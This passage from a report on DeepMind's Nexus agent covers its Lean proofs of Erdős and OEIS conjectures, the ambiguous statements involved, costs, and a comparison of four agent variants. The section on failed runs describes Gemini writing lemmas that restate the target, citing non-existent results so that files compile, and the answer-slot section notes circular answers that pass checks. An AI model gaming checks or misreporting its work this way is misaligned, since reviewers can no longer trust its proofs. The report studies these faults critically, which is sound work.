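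For this reason, the maintainers inspect the statement by hand whenever someone reports a proof of an open conjecture. DeepMind's mathematicians did the same each time Nexus solved an Erdős problem. Waiting for a proof before checking the statement saves a lot of work, because only the few statements with proofs need close attention.

### "Density" in Erdős problems 125 and 741

Two of the Erdős problems depended on the meaning of "density", a word with several exact definitions. A set's natural density is the limit, as N grows, of the share of the numbers from 1 to N that belong to the set. Some sets have no natural density because the share never approaches a limit. For example, the share of numbers with an odd number of digits keeps swinging between about 1/11 and 10/11, so the set of these numbers has a lower density of 1/11 and an upper density of 10/11.

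Problem 741(i) starts with a set A such that the sums of two members of A have positive density. It asks whether one can always split A into two parts so that the sums within each part also have positive density. The first Lean version used natural density, and agent D disproved it. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the online catalogue of Erdős problems, then pointed out that Erdős had probably meant upper density. The team changed the statement to use upper density, and the agent proved that such a split always exists.

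The second proof helps explain the difference. It divides the number line into blocks, each far longer than everything before it, and assigns the members of A in successive blocks to the two parts in turn. At the end of a block, the part that has just received new members has a large share of sums, while the other part's share may be smaller. Both parts reach a large share again and again, which is enough for positive upper density. Natural density would also require the shares to approach a limit, which this construction does not ensure.

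In problem 125, which concerns sums of numbers with restricted digits, the agent also first found a proof for natural density. The team changed the statement to lower density, and the agent then proved that the lower density is zero. Its proof finds larger and larger values of N at which the share of numbers up to N that are such sums has fallen by at least another 1%, so the share gets arbitrarily close to zero.

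This result also covers the literal reading, because a set with lower density zero cannot have a positive natural density. But it does not determine the upper density. Participants in the discussion on Bloom's site pointed out that the share could rise again between those values of N.

Lean could not have detected either ambiguity, since natural density is a valid definition. The proofs were useful because they led people to recheck the wording. After correcting the statements, the team could run the agent on them without checking a new argument line by line.

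### Green's problem 57

Asking the person who posed a problem can matter a great deal, as with Problem 57 on the mathematician Ben Green's list of 100 open problems. Green asks whether two collections of functions, both with a kind of quadratic structure, are the same. The functions assign a number to each element of an Abelian group, which is a set with an addition in which order does not matter.

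Agent D solved the problem for functions whose values are real numbers. Green then told the team that he had meant complex numbers, which also include multiples of the square root of −1. Agent D's theorem was correct, but it did not answer his question.

The agent could not immediately solve the complex version. A numerical search then suggested that the two collections differ even for a group with only three elements, and produced a candidate linear test to separate them. The search used floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers, so it could not prove the counterexample. The team wrote a Lean statement asserting that the candidate worked, and the agent proved it.

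The agent therefore had help solving the intended problem. Green clarified the question, the counterexample came from numerical work, people wrote the new formal statement, and the agent wrote the proof.

### Valid but useless answers

Problems that ask for an answer as well as a proof need an extra check, because a model can fill the answer slot with an expression that restates the question, as with the Hadwiger–Nelson problem.

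In the files that Nexus used, the slot is part of the theorem's statement. Filling it changes the statement, so SafeVerify's usual comparison would report a mismatch unless the target contains the same answer. Formal Conjectures has since moved the answer into a separate definition, partly to make life easier for checking tools:

```
def smallest_n.answer : ℕ := sorry

@[question value]
theorem smallest_n : IsLeast {n : ℕ | P n} smallest_n.answer := by
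  sorry
```

The theorem states that the answer is the smallest natural number with some property P. SafeVerify lets a submission complete the definition because the definition contains `sorry`, but the theorem must stay the same.

The separate definition also fixes the answer's type in advance. A bare `sorry` in the statement, as in `1 / 2 * 2 = sorry`, would leave the type open and allow two answers. If a fraction replaced the `sorry`, Lean would use fractions throughout the equation, and the correct answer would be 1. If a natural number replaced it, Lean would round 1/2 down to 0, and the correct answer would be 0.

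A model could still give a useless answer that only restates the problem, such as `sInf {n : ℕ | P n}`, Lean's expression for the smallest natural number with property P. The *Formal Conjectures* paper therefore leaves it to mathematicians, or to capable AI systems, to judge whether an answer is useful. A fixed rule would be hard to write, since a complicated expression can be a real answer to one problem and a restatement of another.

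Yes-or-no questions no longer have an answer slot. The file states the claim directly, and a prover has to prove either the claim or its negation, so it cannot give a circular answer.

### Test lemmas for machine-translated conjectures

DeepMind also ran agent D on conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). Gemini translated these conjectures into Lean, so the team added another safeguard. Before attempting a conjecture, the agent had to prove test lemmas confirming that the Lean definition produces the first few terms of the sequence.

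Sequence A051293, for example, counts the nonempty subsets of {1, …, n} whose members have an integer average. For n = 3 there are five: {1}, {2}, {3}, {1, 3} and {1, 2, 3}. Suppose that a translator writes this definition and test:

```
def a (n : ℕ) : ℕ :=
  ((Finset.Icc 1 n).powerset.filter
    (fun s => s.card ∣ s.sum id)).card

theorem test_three : a 3 = 5 := by
  sorry
```

The definition counts the subsets whose size divides their sum, but the translator left out the word "nonempty". The empty set has size 0 and sum 0, and in Lean 0 divides 0, so the definition counts six subsets instead of five. The test lemma is therefore false, so the agent cannot go on to the conjecture.

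Such tests check the definition of the sequence but not the conjecture about it. The conjecture that agent D proved for A051293 gives a precise formula for how fast the sequence grows:

```
a(n) = (2ⁿ⁺¹/n) · (1 + 1/n + 3/n² + 13/n³ + 75/n⁴ + 541/n⁵ + error)
```

The error must shrink faster than 1/n⁵. If a translation allowed a larger error, every test lemma would still hold, and the agent could prove a much weaker theorem. Checking a few early terms may also miss a definition that is wrong only for larger n. The team therefore reviewed the results by hand and counted only conjectures it judged to be correctly translated and previously unproved.

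### What is left for experts to review

With formal checking, experts mostly don't need to go through a proof line by line. Tsoukalas and colleagues describe it more modestly, as a filter that helps people decide which proofs deserve their attention. Experts still have to review the statement being proved and decide whether the result is new and interesting.

Yanahama and Sannai's tool reduces the work of reviewing a theorem's statement. It finds the definitions and other items in a Lean project that can affect the statement's meaning, leaving out those that matter only for the proof. For one version of Carleson's theorem, a result about Fourier series, it reduced 1,963 items to 5. The average reduction was between 94% and 99% in three projects that consist mostly of proofs.

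The tool assumes that Mathlib's definitions are correct, so the reduction is greatest in fields that Mathlib already covers well. In a cryptography project built mainly from new definitions, it was only 27%. These figures are based on the number of items, not the hours spent checking them, and one subtle definition may take longer to check than dozens of simple ones.

The risk is also higher where Mathlib covers little of the relevant mathematics. Patel and colleagues cite a run of another system, LeanMarathon, on a problem whose background theory was missing from Mathlib. The output passed every structural check but established nothing mathematically.

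Lean also cannot check whether someone has already proved a theorem. Formal Conjectures has a second test set of 100 statements that its maintainers believed to be open. They have since reclassified 17 as solved, including three that had already been settled in the literature. Finding such cases requires searching papers that may use different terms for the same idea.

Checking a proof does not show whether the theorem is interesting. Tsoukalas and colleagues say that the two OEIS conjectures whose proofs they present had probably received little attention. They add that for A051293, much of the work had gone into finding the formula. The Lean proof confirms the formula and spares the person who proposed it a long and possibly tedious calculation.

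## The run on open problems, February to May 2026

DeepMind tried agent D, the full version of Nexus, on two sets of open problems. The agent solved 9 of 353 problems (2.5%) from the mathematician Paul Erdős and 44 of 492 conjectures (8.9%) from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). The percentages are hard to compare because the team assembled the sets differently.

### The 353 Erdős problems

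Thomas Bloom's online catalogue lists more than 1,200 problems that Erdős posed. Erdős stated some of them ambiguously, and Quanta Magazine reports that Bloom worked out the most sensible version of each. Volunteers have translated part of the catalogue into Lean for Formal Conjectures. DeepMind attempted every open Erdős problem in that collection as of early February 2026 and stopped a search if it found no proof within 3,000 episodes. With ten subagents and up to 90 edits per episode, that limit allows about 300 episodes per subagent and up to 270,000 edits per problem.

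Because the team attempted every available statement, it could not raise its success rate by picking easy problems. But volunteers chose which problems to formalize, and Tsoukalas and colleagues acknowledge a bias towards those that suit formalization. These problems mostly use concepts that Mathlib already covers, which gives a prover more theorems to work with. The success rate on the rest of the catalogue would probably be lower.

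Problems that the catalogue marks as open may also have been solved already. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) makes this point about another project, in which an AI system screened 700 problems marked as open and experts evaluated the output. The project's result of 13 out of 700 is not a success rate for proofs, because the 13 include solutions that already existed in the literature and nobody had checked independently that all 700 problems were open. Agent D found a proof in each of its nine cases, but the same uncertainty applies to whether its 353 problems were open.

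The problems also vary in difficulty by "several orders of magnitude", according to a warning on the mathematician Terence Tao's public wiki of AI contributions to Erdős problems, which lists DeepMind's results. The warning, reported in The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem*, adds that many of the easier problems have had little serious study. A problem can therefore stay open for decades because few people tried it.

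Bloom hoped that clearing away the obscure problems would leave a core of interesting, difficult ones. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, presents a benchmark of 68 such problems, which Bloom chose for interest and difficulty from 652 that were open in August 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%) with a budget of $300 per problem. Agent D's success rate was similar, at 2.5%, but the problems in Formal Conjectures were not selected for difficulty, so the two rates do not show that the systems are equally capable.

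### The 492 OEIS conjectures

The OEIS lists integer sequences along with their known and conjectured properties. DeepMind started with 2,649 open conjectures and prompted Gemini to choose 500 that were non-trivial, interesting, not famous and well suited to automated proof. A Gemini-based agent then translated them into Lean. A Lean upgrade made eight unusable, leaving 492.

This selection favours conjectures that a prover can handle, which partly explains why the success rate is higher than for the Erdős problems. Errors in the machine translation lower the rate, because some of the 492 statements may have been mistranslated and a proof of a mistranslated statement did not count.

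One of the 44, a conjecture from 2018, shows what such a result can look like. It starts with the numbers 1, 5, 73, 1445 and so on, given by

```
s(m) = sum over k from 0 to m of  C(m,k)² · C(m+k,k)²
```

where C(m,k) is the number of ways to choose k things from m. Put s(i + j) in row i and column j of a square table, counting rows and columns from 0 to n, and let a(n) be the table's determinant. For n = 1, this is 1 × 73 − 5 × 5 = 48. The conjecture concerns the infinite series

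```
a(0) + a(1)·x/3 + a(2)·x²/9 + … = 1 + 16x + 17984x² + …
```

and predicts that its eighth root also has only integer coefficients.

The agent's proof uses the fact that every s(m) leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4. Subtracting the top row of the table from each of the other n rows therefore makes every entry in those rows divisible by 4. This does not change the determinant, so the determinant must be divisible by 4ⁿ. A similar step with division by 3 shows that the determinant is also divisible by 3ⁿ. Together with a(1) = 48, this means that every coefficient of the series after the first is a multiple of 16. Any series of the form 1 + 16(…) with integer coefficients in the brackets has an eighth root with integer coefficients, which can be found one at a time.

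### The nine solved Erdős problems

| Problem | Year | What agent D proved | Relation to the numbered problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12(i) | 1970 | There is an infinite set in which no member divides the sum of two larger members, with at least a constant times √N members up to N for all large N. | First of three questions |
| 12(ii) | 1970 | For any ε > 0, such a set can have at least N^(1−ε) members up to N for all large N. | Second of three questions |
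| 26 | 1995 | There is a sequence A whose reciprocals have an infinite sum, but for every k ≥ 1, the multiples of the numbers a + k (with a in A) have upper density below 3/4. | Variant, not posed by Erdős |
| 125 | 1996 | The sums of numbers with only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 and in base 4 have lower density zero. | Main question, for lower density |
| 138 | 1981 | The gaps between consecutive van der Waerden numbers grow without limit. | Variant, a side question by Erdős |
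| 152 | 1994 | If a large finite set has no repeated sums of two members, many of those sums have no neighbouring sum. | Main question |
| 741(i) | 1994 | If the sums of two members of A have positive upper density, one can split A so that the sums within each part do too. | First question, for upper density |
| 741(ii) | 1994 | There is a set whose sums of two members cover all natural numbers, but however one splits it, the sums within at least one part have arbitrarily long gaps. | Second question |
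| 846 | 1992 | There is an infinite set of points in which any n points include at least n/2 with no three on a line, but no finite number of sets with that property cover it. | Main question |

These nine statements belong to seven numbered problems. The third question of problem 12, whether the reciprocals of such a set can have an infinite sum, was still open when the paper appeared in May.

For problem 152, the agent proved that a set of n members has at least (n² − 100n − 16)/16 isolated sums. This bound is negative up to n = 100, so it is useful only for larger n, but Erdős asked only about large sets.

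The proof of 741(ii) builds a set with long stretches that are empty except for one member. Some larger numbers can be written as a sum of two members only by using that member. When the set is split in two, only the part containing it can produce those sums, so the other part's sums have a gap there, and the gaps get longer from one stretch to the next. The summary table in the first version of the paper wrongly gives the opposite result, that the gaps stay bounded for every split.

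### Problem 138: a complete proof

An arithmetic progression is a list of evenly spaced numbers, such as 3, 7, 11. The van der Waerden number W(k) is the smallest N for which every colouring of the numbers 1 to N in red and blue contains an arithmetic progression of k numbers of one colour. For example, W(3) = 9. Colouring the numbers 1 to 8 red, red, blue, blue, red, red, blue, blue avoids a three-number progression of one colour, but every colouring of 1 to 9 contains one.

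Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 138* documents the Lean version, which first defines the set of all N that guarantee such a progression. The Lean version separately states van der Waerden's theorem that this set is never empty. The theorem matters because Lean defines the smallest member of an empty set of natural numbers as 0.

Erdős asked whether W(k + 1) − W(k) grows without limit. Agent D proved the stronger statement

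```
W(k + 1) ≥ W(k) + k
```

The definition of W(k) implies that some colouring of the numbers 1 to W(k) − 1 contains no k evenly spaced numbers of one colour. The proof extends this colouring to the next k numbers without creating k + 1 evenly spaced numbers of one colour. The longer colouring ends at W(k) + k − 1, so W(k + 1) is at least W(k) + k.

To extend the colouring, go through the new numbers in order. Colour each number n red unless that would complete k + 1 evenly spaced red numbers, in which case colour it blue. This procedure fails only if blue would also complete such a progression. There would then be step sizes d and e for which

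```
n − d, n − 2d, …, n − kd   are all red
n − e, n − 2e, …, n − ke   are all blue
```

The original colouring contains no k evenly spaced numbers of one colour, so at least one number in each row must be new. The largest number in the red row is n − d, so n − d is new. Since n is also one of the k new numbers, d is at most k − 1. For the same reason, e is at most k − 1.

The number n − de is e steps back along the red row, so it is red. It is also d steps back along the blue row, so it is blue. No number has both colours, so the procedure never fails, which completes the proof.

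For example, when d = 2 and e = 1, the red row begins n − 2, n − 4 and the blue row begins n − 1, n − 2, so both rows contain n − 2.

The bound is far below the true gaps. The next known values are W(4) = 35 and W(5) = 178, so the first two gaps are 26 and 143, while the theorem guarantees only 3 and 4. Mathematicians already knew that W(k) grows at least as fast as a constant times 2ᵏ, but that did not answer Erdős's question, because a sequence can grow quickly and still have small gaps between some consecutive values.

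In the discussion on his site, Bloom noted that the argument generalizes to colourings that avoid progressions of different lengths in the two colours. He asked what it could prove for more than two colours.

The main question of problem 138 is about much stronger bounds on W(k) itself. One example, according to the copy of the catalogue page that primereboot.pages.dev published in January 2026, is a question for which Erdős offered $500, whether W(k) eventually exceeds every exponential function of k. Agent D's proof does not help with this. In June, Fox and Hunter (2026) proved the corresponding statement for three colours in *Three-color van der Waerden numbers grow super-exponentially*.

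### Problem 125: gaps at every scale

Problem 125 concerns the sums a + b in which a has only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 and b has only those digits in base 4. Erdős conjectured in 1996 that these sums have positive density, as Hasler and Melfi recount in *On sums of distinct powers of 3 and 4* (2024). Hasler and Melfi had shown that the lower density is at most 1015/1458, or about 0.696, according to the copy of the problem's page at primereboot.pages.dev. Agent D proved that the lower density is zero.

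The largest a below 81 is 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40, and the largest b below 64 is 1 + 4 + 16 = 21. Their sum is 61. Any larger sum needs an a of at least 81 or a b of at least 64, so 62 and 63 are missing.

The same thing happens at higher powers. The largest a below 3⁵ = 243 is 121, and the largest b below 4⁴ = 256 is 85. Their sum is 206, so 207 to 242 are missing. This gap is much longer because 243 and 256 are relatively close. If a power of 3 and a power of 4 were both equal to some large M, the largest a below M would be about M/2 and the largest b about M/3. The sums would then stop at about 5M/6, so the last sixth of the numbers below M would be missing.

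The proof shows that such gaps recur throughout the number line. Split off the last k digits of a in base 3 and the last m digits of b in base 4:

```
a = 3ᵏ·a′ + r      r is at most about 3ᵏ/2
b = 4ᵐ·b′ + s      s is at most about 4ᵐ/3
```

Suppose for a moment that 3ᵏ and 4ᵐ both equal M. Then a + b = M(a′ + b′) + (r + s). Since a′ and b′ also have only the digits 0 and 1, a′ + b′ is another sum of the same kind. Every sum below M·N therefore comes from a sum a′ + b′ below N and a remainder r + s of at most about 5M/6, so the share of numbers up to M·N that are sums is at most about 5/6 of the share up to N.

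Apart from 3⁰ = 4⁰ = 1, powers of 3 and 4 are never equal, and their difference adds an error of at most |4ᵐ − 3ᵏ|·N to the remainder. But because log 4/log 3 is irrational, a theorem of Dirichlet guarantees arbitrarily large k and m for which 4ᵐ/3ᵏ is as close to 1 as one likes. For any N, one can therefore choose k and m so that the error is tiny compared with M. The agent's proof uses the factor 0.99 instead of 5/6, which leaves plenty of room for the error.

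One can now repeat the argument starting from M·N, with a new and even closer pair of powers. Each round multiplies the share by at most 0.99, so it is below one half after 69 rounds and gets arbitrarily close to zero with enough rounds. The lower density is therefore zero.

### Searching for a parameter and a proof together

DeepMind also used agent D on questions from mathematicians' own research. According to Aarhus University, Gergely Bérczi was the first research mathematician to work with Nexus, and his tasks included finding suitable problems. People chose these problems individually, so the successes do not show how often the agent succeeds.

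One question came from optimization. In a min-max problem, one player chooses x to make a function f(x, y) small, and another chooses y to make it large. Gradient descent-ascent repeatedly moves x a small step downhill and y a small step uphill. This can fail even for simple functions such as f(x, y) = xy. With step size 0.1, each step multiplies the squared distance from the solution (0, 0) by 1.01, so the points spiral outwards.

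The anchored version also pulls each new point back towards the starting point:

```
x(t+1) = x(t) − η(t)·(slope of f in x) + β(t)·(x(0) − x(t))
y(t+1) = y(t) + η(t)·(slope of f in y) + β(t)·(y(0) − y(t))
```

Here η(t) is the step size and β(t) is the strength of the pull. How quickly the method converges depends on the schedule, which is how these two values change over time. Work from 2019 had proved a rate slower than 1/t for functions that are convex in x and concave in y. At a rate of 1/t, taking ten times as many steps reduces the guaranteed error to a tenth.

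The team did not give the agent a fixed schedule. It put the schedule between EVOLVE-VALUE markers, so that the agent could change it while working on the proof. In outline, such a file looks like this:

```
schedule :=
  -- EVOLVE-VALUE-START
  sorry
  -- EVOLVE-VALUE-END

theorem: with this schedule, the error after t steps is at most C/t
  -- EVOLVE-BLOCK-START
  sorry
  -- EVOLVE-BLOCK-END
```

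The agent found a new schedule and proved the 1/t rate for it. Searching for the schedule and the proof together is useful because the agent can use a failed proof step to adjust the schedule, and a different schedule can make a difficult estimate easy. The theorem also rules out useless schedules. For example, with a step size of zero, the method would never leave its starting point, so the claimed rate would be false.

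Earlier researchers had analysed the method by approximating its steps with a continuous curve described by a differential equation. The agent worked directly with the separate steps. DeepMind published the proof in ordinary language, and Yang Cai and Weiqiang Zheng have since extended the result.

In algebraic geometry, the agent solved two of four open problems about Hilbert functions, including one that had been open for about fifteen years. It proved a result about any two different monomials of equal degree in three variables, such as x³y and xy²z. The numbers of monomials of degree 0, 1, 2 and so on that divide at least one of the two form a log-concave sequence, meaning that the square of each number is at least the product of its two neighbours.

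### How the unsuccessful runs failed

Agent D found no proof for 344 of the 353 Erdős problems. The best-rated sketches that the team examined often hid the whole difficulty in one lemma or relied on made-up results. An invented sketch for another of Erdős's questions, whether the ratio W(k + 1)/W(k) grows without limit, shows both faults:

```
-- Known result from the literature on van der Waerden numbers.
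lemma growth (C : ℕ) : ∃ K, ∀ k ≥ K, C * W k < W (k + 1) := by
  sorry

theorem ratio_unbounded :
    ∀ C : ℕ, ∃ K, ∀ k ≥ K, C * W k < W (k + 1) := by
  intro C
  exact growth C
```

The file compiles, but the lemma just restates the theorem under another name, and the comment refers to a result that does not exist. One likely reason Gemini wrote such lemmas despite its instructions is that the prompt also requires a file that compiles, and restating the target is the easiest way to produce one when the model can't find a way to prove it.

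In an informal proof, an invented citation is hard to spot because real proofs also cite results without proving them. A referee has to look up the source, but may trust it without checking if it sounds familiar. In Lean, the remaining `sorry` marks the gap, but both faults still waste a lot of computing. The 344 unsolved problems used about a million episodes, at 3,000 each.

The agent's results vary considerably from run to run, so its failures do not show that it cannot solve these problems. Tsoukalas and colleagues nevertheless conclude that most Erdős problems remain out of its reach. It has succeeded mostly in areas such as combinatorics, number theory and convex optimization, where Mathlib is well developed and problems often split into manageable parts.

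The graph reconstruction conjecture is that one can recover any network with at least three points from the collection of smaller networks made by deleting one point at a time. Experiments with AlphaEvolve had suggested two related conjectures and a reconstruction algorithm. Agent D proved one of the conjectures under strong extra assumptions. It could not prove that the full algorithm works, but its sketches helped the team find simpler versions of the conjectures.

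### How new the results are

After DeepMind posted its solutions on Bloom's site, other mathematicians compared them with earlier work. An internal OpenAI model had independently found the same result for problem 846. Commenters also pointed out that the result follows from an argument in a 2024 paper by Christian Reiher, Vojtěch Rödl and Marcelo Sales. The catalogue had still listed the problem as open, although the argument needed to solve it was already published.

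Agent D's own proof of 846 is short and elegant. It takes a very rapidly growing sequence of numbers and turns each pair a, b from it into a point:

```
(a + b, a² + ab + b²)
```

For any three numbers a, b and c in the sequence, the points for the pairs ab, bc and ca lie on a line with slope a + b + c. With 1, 2 and 4, for example, the points are (3, 7), (6, 28) and (5, 21), and the slope is 7. The sequence grows fast enough that no other three points lie on a line. If one draws each pair as an edge between its two numbers, three points lie on a line exactly when their edges form a triangle.

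Two standard facts about networks finish the proof. First, any network with n edges contains at least n/2 edges that form no triangle, so any n of the points include at least n/2 with no three on a line. Second, by Ramsey's theorem, colouring all the edges between infinitely many numbers with finitely many colours always produces a triangle of a single colour, so if the points are divided into finitely many sets, one of the sets contains three points on a line.

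Erdős and András Sárközy posed Problem 12 in 1970, and later mathematicians published partial results. Agent D builds the required set from widely separated blocks. The numbers within a block are so close together that a can divide b + c only if b + c = 2a. That would make b, a, c an arithmetic progression, and the agent chooses blocks that contain none. Each block also has its own odd prime. Every number in the block is a multiple of that prime, and every number in a later block is one more than a multiple of it. If a is in the block and at least one of b and c comes from a later block, b + c leaves remainder 1 or 2 when divided by the prime, so a does not divide it.

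After DeepMind shared this solution, someone noticed that a small change to the construction in the original 1970 paper would also have answered both questions. No one had published that change in 56 years. Part (ii) implies part (i), since a set with at least N^0.6 members up to N has more than √N. DeepMind counts the two parts separately because Formal Conjectures states them as separate theorems and the agent proved each one independently.

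The variant of problem 26 is also close to earlier work. The mathematician Imre Ruzsa had already answered Erdős's original question with a simple counterexample. Agent D's proof uses the same tool, the Chinese remainder theorem, but needs extra constraints to keep the density low for every shift k.

Seven of the nine results remain after excluding 12(i), which follows from 12(ii), and 846, which follows from the 2024 paper. Tsoukalas and colleagues mention no earlier proof of these seven, although two are variants of the numbered problems. *From Solvers to Research* counted the entries on Tao's wiki as of 30 June 2026 and found more for formalization, for collaboration between people and AI, and for literature searches than for AI working alone.

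## Which parts mattered: the four agents compared

DeepMind used only agent D, the full version of Nexus, in its main run on the Erdős problems. When the team planned that run, simple loops were doing poorly on competition benchmarks and agent D was doing well. Afterwards, the team tried all four agents on the nine problems agent D had solved. Agent A, which has neither AlphaProof nor evolutionary search, also solved all nine, which Tsoukalas and colleagues call surprising.

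They attribute it partly to better language models. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro on 19 February 2026 (Adamczewski, 2026, *OEIS Open*), so the team had probably judged the simple loops by their performance with earlier models.

### How the comparison worked

The subagents within agents C and D share a database, so the team could only test them together. It ran each of these two agents ten times on each problem, with ten subagents per run. The subagents of agents A and B work independently, so the team ran 100 single-subagent attempts and grouped them afterwards. A group of ten is equivalent to one run with ten subagents. The team also formed groups of one, three and six, which showed how smaller runs would have performed and required no new computing.

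A group succeeds if at least one of its attempts finds a proof. The solve rate is the share of groups that succeed, so it is higher than the success rate of a single attempt. For example, agent A's groups of ten attempts solved problem 125 10% of the time, which corresponds to a success rate of about 1% per attempt.

In a real run, the first valid proof stops all the subagents. The team therefore estimated what a successful group would have cost by adding up what every attempt in the group had spent by the time of the earliest proof. For example, if three subagents each spend $10 an hour, and the first proof comes after four hours and another after nine, the group's cost is 3 × 4 × $10 = $120.

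Using more subagents does not always make a proof more expensive. If every subagent had the same small chance of success each hour, ten would find a proof ten times as fast as one, on average, at the same total cost. But even an easy proof takes some time to write, and nine extra subagents duplicate the work during that time. Agent D's results fit this pattern. With three or six subagents, it was more efficient than with ten on the easier problems, but no better on the hardest ones. With a single subagent, it did worse than the basic loop.

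The team measured cost in dollars because the agents use different mixes of models. Agent D, for example, uses Gemini 3.0 Flash to rank sketches and Gemini 3.1 Pro to write them. The dollar cost also indicates how hard the work would be for others to repeat.

### Solve rates

The table shows each agent's solve rate with ten subagents. Each percentage comes from ten groups or runs, so the difference between 90% and 100% is one failure.

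| Problem | A: basic | B: with AlphaProof | C: with evolution | D: full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12(i) | 100% | 100% | 70% | 80% |
| 12(ii) | 100% | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| 26 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 125 | 10% | 20% | 0% | 50% |
| 138 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 152 | 80% | 80% | 30% | 10% |
| 741(i) | 100% | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| 741(ii) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 846 | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% |

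Adding each column gives the number of problems an agent would solve on average if it tried each of the nine once. This is 7.9 for agent A, 8.0 for B, 6.2 for C and 7.2 for D. The basic agent did slightly better overall than the agent whose successes determined the list.

Agent A solved all nine problems, but only one of its ten groups found a proof for problem 125, possibly through a single successful attempt out of a hundred. Running agent A once on each problem, with ten subagents, would give about an 8% chance of solving all nine. For agent D, the chance is about 3%, mainly because of its low solve rate on problem 152.

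Adding AlphaProof to the basic loop made little difference. Agents A and B had the same solve rate on eight problems, and agent B led by one group on problem 125. AlphaProof made more difference when combined with evolutionary search. Agent C never solved problem 125, while agent D solved it in half its runs. On problem 138, agent C's solve rate was 50% and agent D's was 100%, but agent D did worse than agent C on problem 152. One possible reason for the gains is that agent D's subagents share the goals AlphaProof has proved, and its raters also see which goals AlphaProof could close.

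Evolutionary search lowered the average number of solved problems both with and without AlphaProof. This may be because it concentrates the subagents on a few highly rated sketches, which wastes their work if the ratings are wrong.

The prompts also differ. Agent A's pushes Gemini to attempt the whole problem in every session, while agent D's calls for small changes. Some of the difference between these two agents may therefore come from prompt wording.

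### Costs and running times

On problems 125 and 138, agent D's proofs cost between a fifth and a half as much as those of agents A and B. On the other problems, they cost about twice as much. Agent B was cheaper than agent A on 12(ii) and 125, and the difference in their costs was within the margin of error on the other four problems in the paper's main comparison.

Costs varied widely between problems. DeepMind's charts of average costs end at about $22 for problem 741(ii) and at $1,400 for 12(i). Costs also varied a lot between runs of the same agent on the same problem, particularly on 12(ii) and 152.

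Running times broadly followed costs, with agent D much faster than A and B on problems 125 and 138. Each run had a 48-hour limit, so a proof that would have taken longer counted as a failure. The main run had instead been limited to 3,000 episodes, however long they took.

The published costs include only successful groups and runs. On problem 125, agent A needs about ten runs to get one proof and agent D needs about two. If a failed run costs as much as a successful one, counting the failures makes agent D's cost advantage five times as large. On problem 152, agent A needs 1.25 runs per proof and agent D needs ten, so under the same assumption, counting the failures makes agent A's cost advantage eight times as large.

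Tsoukalas and colleagues conclude that the full agent keeps an advantage on the hardest problems. Problem 125 fits this description, since agent A rarely solved it. But on problem 152, the second hardest for agent A, agent D did far worse.

The evidence from problem 152 is also statistically stronger. On problem 125, agents A and D together succeeded in six of twenty tries, and agent D had five of those successes. Randomly shuffling the twenty results between the two agents would give agent D at least five successes about 7% of the time. On problem 152, agent A had eight of the nine successes, and shuffling would give it at least eight about 0.3% of the time.

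### AlphaProof alone and smaller models

AlphaProof alone solved none of the nine problems, although the team gave it about 64 TPU-hours per problem, more than twice the 27.5 it used when called as a tool.

In another test, the team replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro in agent A with a smaller model, either Gemini 3.0 Flash or Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Each had 100 attempts per problem and 24 hours, and neither solved any of the nine problems. Gemini 3.0 Flash also solved none when the team gave it AlphaProof as a tool.

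The choice of language model therefore mattered much more than the other parts. Agent A lost little or nothing on most of these problems by lacking AlphaProof and evolutionary search, but it solved nine problems with Gemini 3.1 Pro and none with a smaller model. AlphaProof could not make up for a weaker language model, probably because the language model still has to find the idea that breaks a hard problem into provable pieces. The smaller models had half as much time as Gemini 3.1 Pro, but that alone probably doesn't explain why they never solved problems such as 741(ii), which the larger model always solved at low cost.

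Tsoukalas and colleagues also credit feedback from the Lean compiler for the basic agent's success. This is plausible, but all four agents receive that feedback, so comparing them cannot show how much it contributes.

### What "a few hundred dollars per problem" includes

The paper's abstract gives the cost of the Erdős solutions as a few hundred dollars per problem, a figure The Decoder repeated. This figure estimates the cost of the language models in successful runs. The team calculated it by multiplying the models' input and output tokens, including reasoning tokens, by Google's public prices.

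The cost formula leaves out AlphaProof, which cost about $60 per problem. According to Tsoukalas and colleagues, adding it would not change the ranking of the agents beyond the margin of error. The formula also omits the cost of the computers that compile the Lean files. Google charges more per token for prompts above 200,000 tokens, but the team applied the lower rate throughout, so any prompts above that length would have cost more than estimated.

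The largest omission is the cost of the 344 problems that agent D failed to solve. DeepMind has not published a total for the run, but if each of the 353 searches had cost $300, the total would have been about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 for each of the nine solutions. The real figure may well be higher, because a successful search stops early while a failed one continues to the limit of 3,000 episodes. AlphaProof, at $60 per problem, would add more than $2,000 per solution.

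Adamczewski and Bloom estimated a similar cost for their benchmark of difficult Erdős problems, about $10,000 per solution at $300 per attempt. Including further attempts with larger budgets, they spent more than $220,000 in total and solved five problems, or about $44,000 per solved problem. Such estimates go out of date quickly. By 29 October 2026, the research group Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, many of them through a single release of proofs by OpenAI.

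Producing a proof again costs roughly a few hundred dollars once somebody knows that the agent can find it. A mathematician with an open problem does not know that in advance and has to budget for failure. Tsoukalas and colleagues acknowledge that their figures do not include the full cost of discovery and that finding tractable problems took considerable computing.

### Are simple loops replacing specialized systems?

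Tsoukalas and colleagues see in their results "an ongoing shift from specialized trained systems toward simple agentic loops". They expect agent D's remaining advantage to shrink as language models improve.

The team compared the agents on nine problems, and included a problem only if agent D had solved it. They did not run agent A on the other 344, so the comparison does not show how many of those agent A could solve, or which agent would have solved more of the full 353.

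This selection favours agent D, which makes agent A's result more impressive. The list excludes every problem that agent D missed, including any that agent A could solve. Problem 152 suggests that such problems exist. Agent D solved it in the main run but in only one of ten runs in the comparison, so its original success may have been lucky. If agent D has a 10% chance of solving each problem of this kind, it should miss about nine for every one it solves. Agent A might solve some of those easily, since it usually solved problem 152. However, the main run had a different limit, so agent D's chances there may have been better than 10%.

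The comparison covered so few problems because it used 220 runs or single attempts per problem, and doing the same for all 353 would have been extremely expensive. Running agent A once on a random sample of the unsolved problems would have cost much less and been a fairer test.

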